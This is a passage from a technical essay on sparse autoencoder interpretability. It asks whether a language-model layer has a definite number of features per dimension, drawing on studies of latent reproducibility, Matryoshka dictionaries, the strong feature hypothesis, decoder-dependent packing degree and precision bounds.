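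Paulo and Belrose provide the most direct evidence on how many would. They pair each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in another, choosing the pairs that maximize the average similarity. Unlike mean maximum cosine similarity, this method cannot match two latents to the same partner. They count a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

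Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. The cosines fell into two fairly distinct groups, so the threshold is less arbitrary here than in the comparison of narrow and wide dictionaries. But the shared fraction still depends on the number of runs. With nine runs, about 65% of a dictionary's latents appeared in at least one of the other eight. The layer has 768 dimensions, so the count is about 18 per dimension if a latent has to recur in one particular second run, and 28 if it has to recur in at least one of eight.

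The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, so some latents would probably still appear in only one run even with more runs.

A smaller share of latents recurred in wider dictionaries. This does not by itself give a stopping point, because the number of recurring latents is the share multiplied by the width. If the share fell from 50% to 40% as the width doubled, the number would still rise by 60%. The number levels off only if the share halves with each doubling. The share also fell when more latents were active at once and rose with longer training, so two researchers studying the same layer at the same width could reach different counts.

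Some of the disagreement between runs may come from latents that stayed near their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the loss of ordinary dictionaries levels off early, while the directions remain near their random start. If this is common, it would help explain why runs agree more after longer training.

A latent that fails to recur can still represent something real, and a count of recurring latents would exclude it. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

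How much such omissions matter depends on what one wants to count. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. This supports using the rule to list the latents that matter most.

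But their experiments on artificial data also show how the rule can miss a real feature. If a feature occupies several dimensions, two runs can find the same subspace but place their latents differently within it. In a ten-dimensional subspace, for example, two sets of ten mutually perpendicular latents, each set rotated at random, would mostly have no match above 0.7, so the rule would count almost none of them. Counting reproducible subspaces would avoid this, but the result would no longer be a number of latents.

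Latents can also be matched by their effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares how removing matched latents changes the output, separately from the cosine of their directions. In DINOv2, a vision model, a higher share of pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6. The share of latents that recur therefore depends on the test as well as the dictionary, and a different test could change how layers compare.

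### Keeping the broad latents

The rules so far try to detect when a dictionary has become too wide. Matryoshka training instead tries to make extra width harmless. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B in which the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720, as well as the full set. The training loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions:

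loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. An early latent for a general feature has to cover all of its cases itself, because the smaller reconstructions do not include the later, more specific latents.

The method greatly reduces absorption. With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one latent per letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. The drawbacks were small. The Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

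In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents for a small model trained on children's stories, one latent responded to female words, including "she" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words, another for female names, and separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". It describes better how the concepts relate, but a count of its latents still includes every level. The dictionary doesn't show whether "Lily" is a feature of its own or a combination of more general ones.

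On artificial data with a known hierarchy, nested training recovered the true directions where ordinary training did not. The researchers had set the number of latents equal to the number of features, so the experiment did not test whether nested training can find the right width. Recovery is also less certain in real models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same latents return in another run or at another sparsity level.

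The five sizes correspond to about 0.9, 2.7, 6.2, 13 and 28 latents per dimension. The researchers chose them by hand, and drawing sizes at random for each training batch gave only slightly worse results, so no size is special to the network. Training wider dictionaries doesn't identify a special size either. When the researchers compared Matryoshka dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, almost all the evaluation scores stayed level or improved with width. Scores for other types of dictionary often declined, which for ordinary dictionaries could at least have been a sign that they were too wide.

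## Is the number of features per dimension well defined?

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have a definite number of features per dimension, because the researchers chose the possible features and could see from the weights which ones each network stored. Researchers disagree about whether language models have such a number, because some expect a finite set of true features and others doubt that one exists. One can also define the number relative to a list of features, a decoder, a distribution of inputs and a permitted error. At present, only this relative version can be measured, and only where someone can supply the list.

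### A finite set that narrow dictionaries summarize

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return some idealized set of features if the dictionary had unlimited width. They think many of these features form clusters, and that the network stores features in the same cluster in nearly identical directions because they have similar effects on its predictions. For example, a model might have several features for periods in different contexts, all of which make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next. A dictionary too narrow to represent each of these features would cover roughly the same inputs with a single, less specific latent.

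If this is right, F is a definite number, but researchers can do much of their work without knowing it. A narrow dictionary would summarize the full set of features, and a wider one would add detail. Bricken and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, and suggest that such summaries could be very useful for large models.

The best evidence for the conjecture is that separately trained networks have similar latents. Bricken and colleagues compared 4,096-latent dictionaries from their two one-layer models. The median latent in one dictionary had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, while the figure for the models' neurons was 0.46. They note that one would expect this if models literally represented a finite, discrete set of features, but they take no position on whether features are real or only a convenient description. But two networks that learned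 the same continuous feature could also produce similar latents, so the result is better evidence of shared structure than of a finite list.

The main difficulty is that we can't take "unlimited width" literally. Dorrell's result implies that an L1 dictionary of unlimited width can have one latent per data point, so its latents would depend on which data points the researcher collected. The idealized set might still exist, but researchers would need a training objective whose best dictionary contains exactly that set, and nobody has demonstrated one for language models.

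Wider dictionaries are also not always more detailed versions of narrow ones. Absorption can stop a general latent, such as the one for words that start with S, from activating on some inputs where the network still uses the feature.

Even if the conjecture is true, the count still matters for some purposes. Someone exploring a model can choose any convenient level of detail, but someone who wants a complete list of features for a safety argument, or the number of features per dimension, can't.

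### Failing to find a set does not show that none exists

Bricken and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that finding the "correct number of features" is not a well-posed problem. Some feature manifolds have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, and the researchers wonder whether this is why latents keep splitting.

The number of features can depend on what we choose to count. The circle of weekdays, for example, is one feature if we count irreducible features as Engels and colleagues define them, two if we count dimensions, and seven if we count the discrete states that Gupta and colleagues found. A continuous range of colours has no obvious equivalent of the seven days, so a list of one-dimensional features for it could have any length.

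How much this matters depends on what proportion of features are continuous, which nobody knows. Suppose a layer had 10,000 discrete features plus the three circles for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century. Counting each circle as one feature gives 10,003, and counting each weekday, month and year separately gives 10,119, a difference of about 1%. If most features were continuous, the count would have little meaning.

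Leask and colleagues doubt that sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a unique, complete and indivisible set of features. They found that narrow dictionaries missed information and that many latents in a wide one could be broken down into parts, so they conclude that no single width gives a canonical set and advise researchers to choose a width that suits the task. But they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

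Their experiments would not support the stronger conclusion that no canonical units exist. In their example of coloured shapes, the network has six features even though a wide dictionary has nine latents. Autoencoders have also missed known features in several experiments on artificial data. We should therefore expect these failures whether or not a canonical set exists.

Latents have parts, and the same parts recur in many latents. If anything, this is mild evidence that there are units more basic than latents. However, the parts might divide further, perhaps without end.

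To show that a layer has no canonical set of features, researchers would need at least two different dictionaries that describe the layer equally well on every relevant test, including interventions on the network. Existing comparisons use only a few of these tests.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions the idea of a complete catalogue in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of their features as "atoms", his term for directions in activation space, while in the strong version they represent all or nearly all of them this way. If each atom also has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation, the strong version implies that a long enough catalogue of atoms describes the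 whole computation. Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak version and the strong one is probably false.

One of his arguments is that people can split or combine concepts almost arbitrarily. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" should also be a feature. This is a good reason not to count human concepts, but it is a weaker objection to counting directions, because experiments can test whether a network has a separate direction for greyhounds, however people classify dogs.

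Smith also argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary with context. When he studied how small Pythia models process relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But across the full dataset, the inputs that most strongly activated these latents suggested more specific roles for many of them. A researcher who labelled latents by such inputs might therefore count several features where the computation for relative clauses uses only one.

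His most far-reaching argument is that a system can know something without having a part that represents it. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, without representing the reasons for its choice anywhere. Smith calls this tacit representation, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The argument weakens estimates like Olah's billion features, which infer the number of features from what a model knows. But it doesn't show that F is undefined, because a layer could have a definite number of atoms even if listing them left much of its computation undescribed.

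In a later review of his post, Smith wrote that he should have said the hypothesis "is wrong". He argues that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He finds it more defensible to claim only that atoms are a network's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, but he is sceptical of this too. Counting directions requires only this weaker claim, so his critique is a stronger objection to the idea that a catalogue of features would explain the network than to the idea that there is a definite number of them.

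Smith also pointed out that stronger versions of the hypothesis predict that wide enough dictionaries will converge on one set of features, and said he knew of no evidence for this "even in toy models". That is too pessimistic about artificial data, where the Conjecture team's dictionaries recovered nearly all the true features and dead latents began to appear near the right width. He still seems to be right about language models.

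### Features per dimension for a stated decoder

Shi and colleagues define a version of the ratio that avoids the question of whether features exist independently of how one reads them. They start from a definition of superposition by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- **Interference:** each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
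- **Recoverability:** a single decoder, which estimates feature values from the activation vector, is accurate enough for every feature in the set.

The measure of accuracy for feature i is

R²ᵢ = 1 − (average squared error in fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ)

This is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. The condition is that R²ᵢ must be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error. The packing degree is then

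κ = (size of the largest set that meets both conditions) / d

where the decoder has to belong to a stated class, such as linear maps or linear maps followed by a ReLU.

The number of features per dimension can depend on the decoder. In the earlier example, a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two features, each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p). The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 at every value of p, because half the variance of h comes from the other feature and a linear map can't remove it.

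| Decoder | Probability of each feature (p) | R² | Permitted error (ε) | Packing degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2 |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Linear | any | 0.50 | 0.05 or 0.2 | 0 |

The encoding is the same in every row. A researcher who tested it only with linear probes might conclude that the layer stores neither feature accurately.

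The same choice affects how many features a larger layer can hold. Suppose at most k features are present at once. According to the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect, a single linear map that recovers every such combination needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to k², while a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of each vector needs a number proportional to k. Both numbers also include a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) extends the bounds for linear decoders to decoders with a bias and an activation function, which are closer to what a network's next layer computes.

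It seems natural to allow only decoders that the network itself could implement. Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders partly because they worried that stronger methods could recover features the model cannot access, whereas an autoencoder's encoder resembles the model's own MLP layers. But this restriction doesn't settle how much error to permit, and Shi and colleagues note that a later layer can use a feature without reconstructing its value accurately.

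The packing degree also differs slightly from the features-per-dimension ratio. It counts only overlapping features, so it is 0 for a layer that stores d features at right angles. Getting a ratio of 1 in this case would require dropping the interference condition.

A more serious limitation is that the definition requires a list of features and their directions, which, as Prieto and colleagues point out, nobody has for most real models. They have one for their own small networks because they train those networks to store which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia.

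The list also has to exclude redundant entries. Suppose a layer stores "blue" and "square" at right angles in two dimensions, and someone adds a third feature to the list that counts how many of these two are present. The same activation vectors can be written as a sum over all three features, with overlapping directions, and a linear decoder recovers all three exactly. Without the interference condition, the number of features per dimension rises from 1 to 1.5, although the layer has not changed. Adding more combinations can raise it without limit.

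Real features are often partly redundant, so a rule against exact duplicates would not be enough. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the word "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" because the two often occur in the same passages. They show that a linear decoder can recover any number of features from d dimensions if the features are so correlated that their values vary in only d independent ways. A high ratio of features to dimensions may then reflect redundancy among the listed features more than the layer's ability to keep separate things apart.

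### Finite precision caps the count

Even without a list, a layer cannot store infinitely many distinguishable features, because computers store each number with finite precision. If every entry of the activation vector lies between −R and R, and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, then the number of distinguishable vectors is at most

(1 + 2R/δ)^d

A 16-bit number has at most 2¹⁶ values, so a layer that stores each of its 768 dimensions as a 16-bit number has at most 2^12,288 different vectors. Suppose each feature is either present or absent. If every combination of features must produce a different vector, the layer can store at most 12,288 features, or 16 per dimension. If only combinations of 40 features must produce different vectors, the limit is about 10⁹⁴ features.

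With 8-bit numbers, these limits fall to 8 per dimension and about 3 × 10⁴⁷ features in total. The rounding might hardly affect the network's predictions, so it would be odd to say that it had halved the number of features. Precision only sets an upper limit, just as a hard disk's capacity limits how many files it can hold without determining how many are on it.

The number of weights also limits how many features a layer can compute. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has about d² weights, and if each has finite precision, the layer can carry out only a limited number of different computations. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit that if a network of fixed depth must be able to compute any task in a certain family of logical functions, its number of outputs is at most proportional to d²/log d. Up to an unspecified constant factor, this is about 116 outputs per dimension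 for 768 dimensions and 209 for 1,536, so this limit isn't a fixed number of features per dimension either. It also applies only to computing features, since representing them can take far fewer dimensions.

### Counting boxes along a curve

Even if the count depends on the permitted error, the way it changes with the error might be a stable property of the layer. Similarly, in geometry, covering a smooth curve one metre long takes about 10 boxes with sides of 10 cm, or about 100 with sides of 1 cm. The number of boxes grows as 1/s, where s is the side of a box. For a smooth surface, it grows as 1/s². This exponent, called the box-counting dimension, describes the shape without reference to box size.

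The width N(error, L0) that a dictionary needs behaves similarly in simple cases. For activation vectors spread around a circle, with one active latent, the required width was 10, 32 and 100 for squared errors of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The width is therefore proportional to 1/error when the error is unsquared, the same rate as for a curve. The exponent of 1 measures the dimension of the circle, not the number of features.

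The comparison also applies to a layer with a finite set of features. If we cover 50 separate points with ever smaller boxes, the number of boxes stops growing at 50 once each box is smaller than the gaps between the points. If the required dictionary width also stopped growing as the permitted error fell, that would be good evidence that the layer has a definite number of features.

For real dictionaries, this is only an analogy, because several latents combine to reconstruct each vector. The rate would not be stable in several situations:

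- **L0 changes.** On the circle, two active latents allow an exact reconstruction with four latents in total, so below some error the required width stops growing.
- **The layer contains a mixture.** A ribbon looks like a curve to boxes wider than the ribbon and like a surface to smaller ones. Similarly, discrete and continuous features could dominate the growth in width at different levels of error.
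- **The loss has a floor.** As the permitted loss approaches the floor, the required width grows without limit.
- **Training is uneven.** If wider dictionaries are further from convergence, the measured rate partly reflects the training budget.

In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the required width does not grow at a stable rate as the loss falls. If we write the width as a power of 1/loss, the exponent is about 3.4 between the two narrowest dictionaries and about 11.6 between the two widest. Subtracting the earlier fit's floor of 0.94 from the loss gives a roughly constant exponent of 2.2, but only because that fit assumed a constant rate of decline towards the floor.
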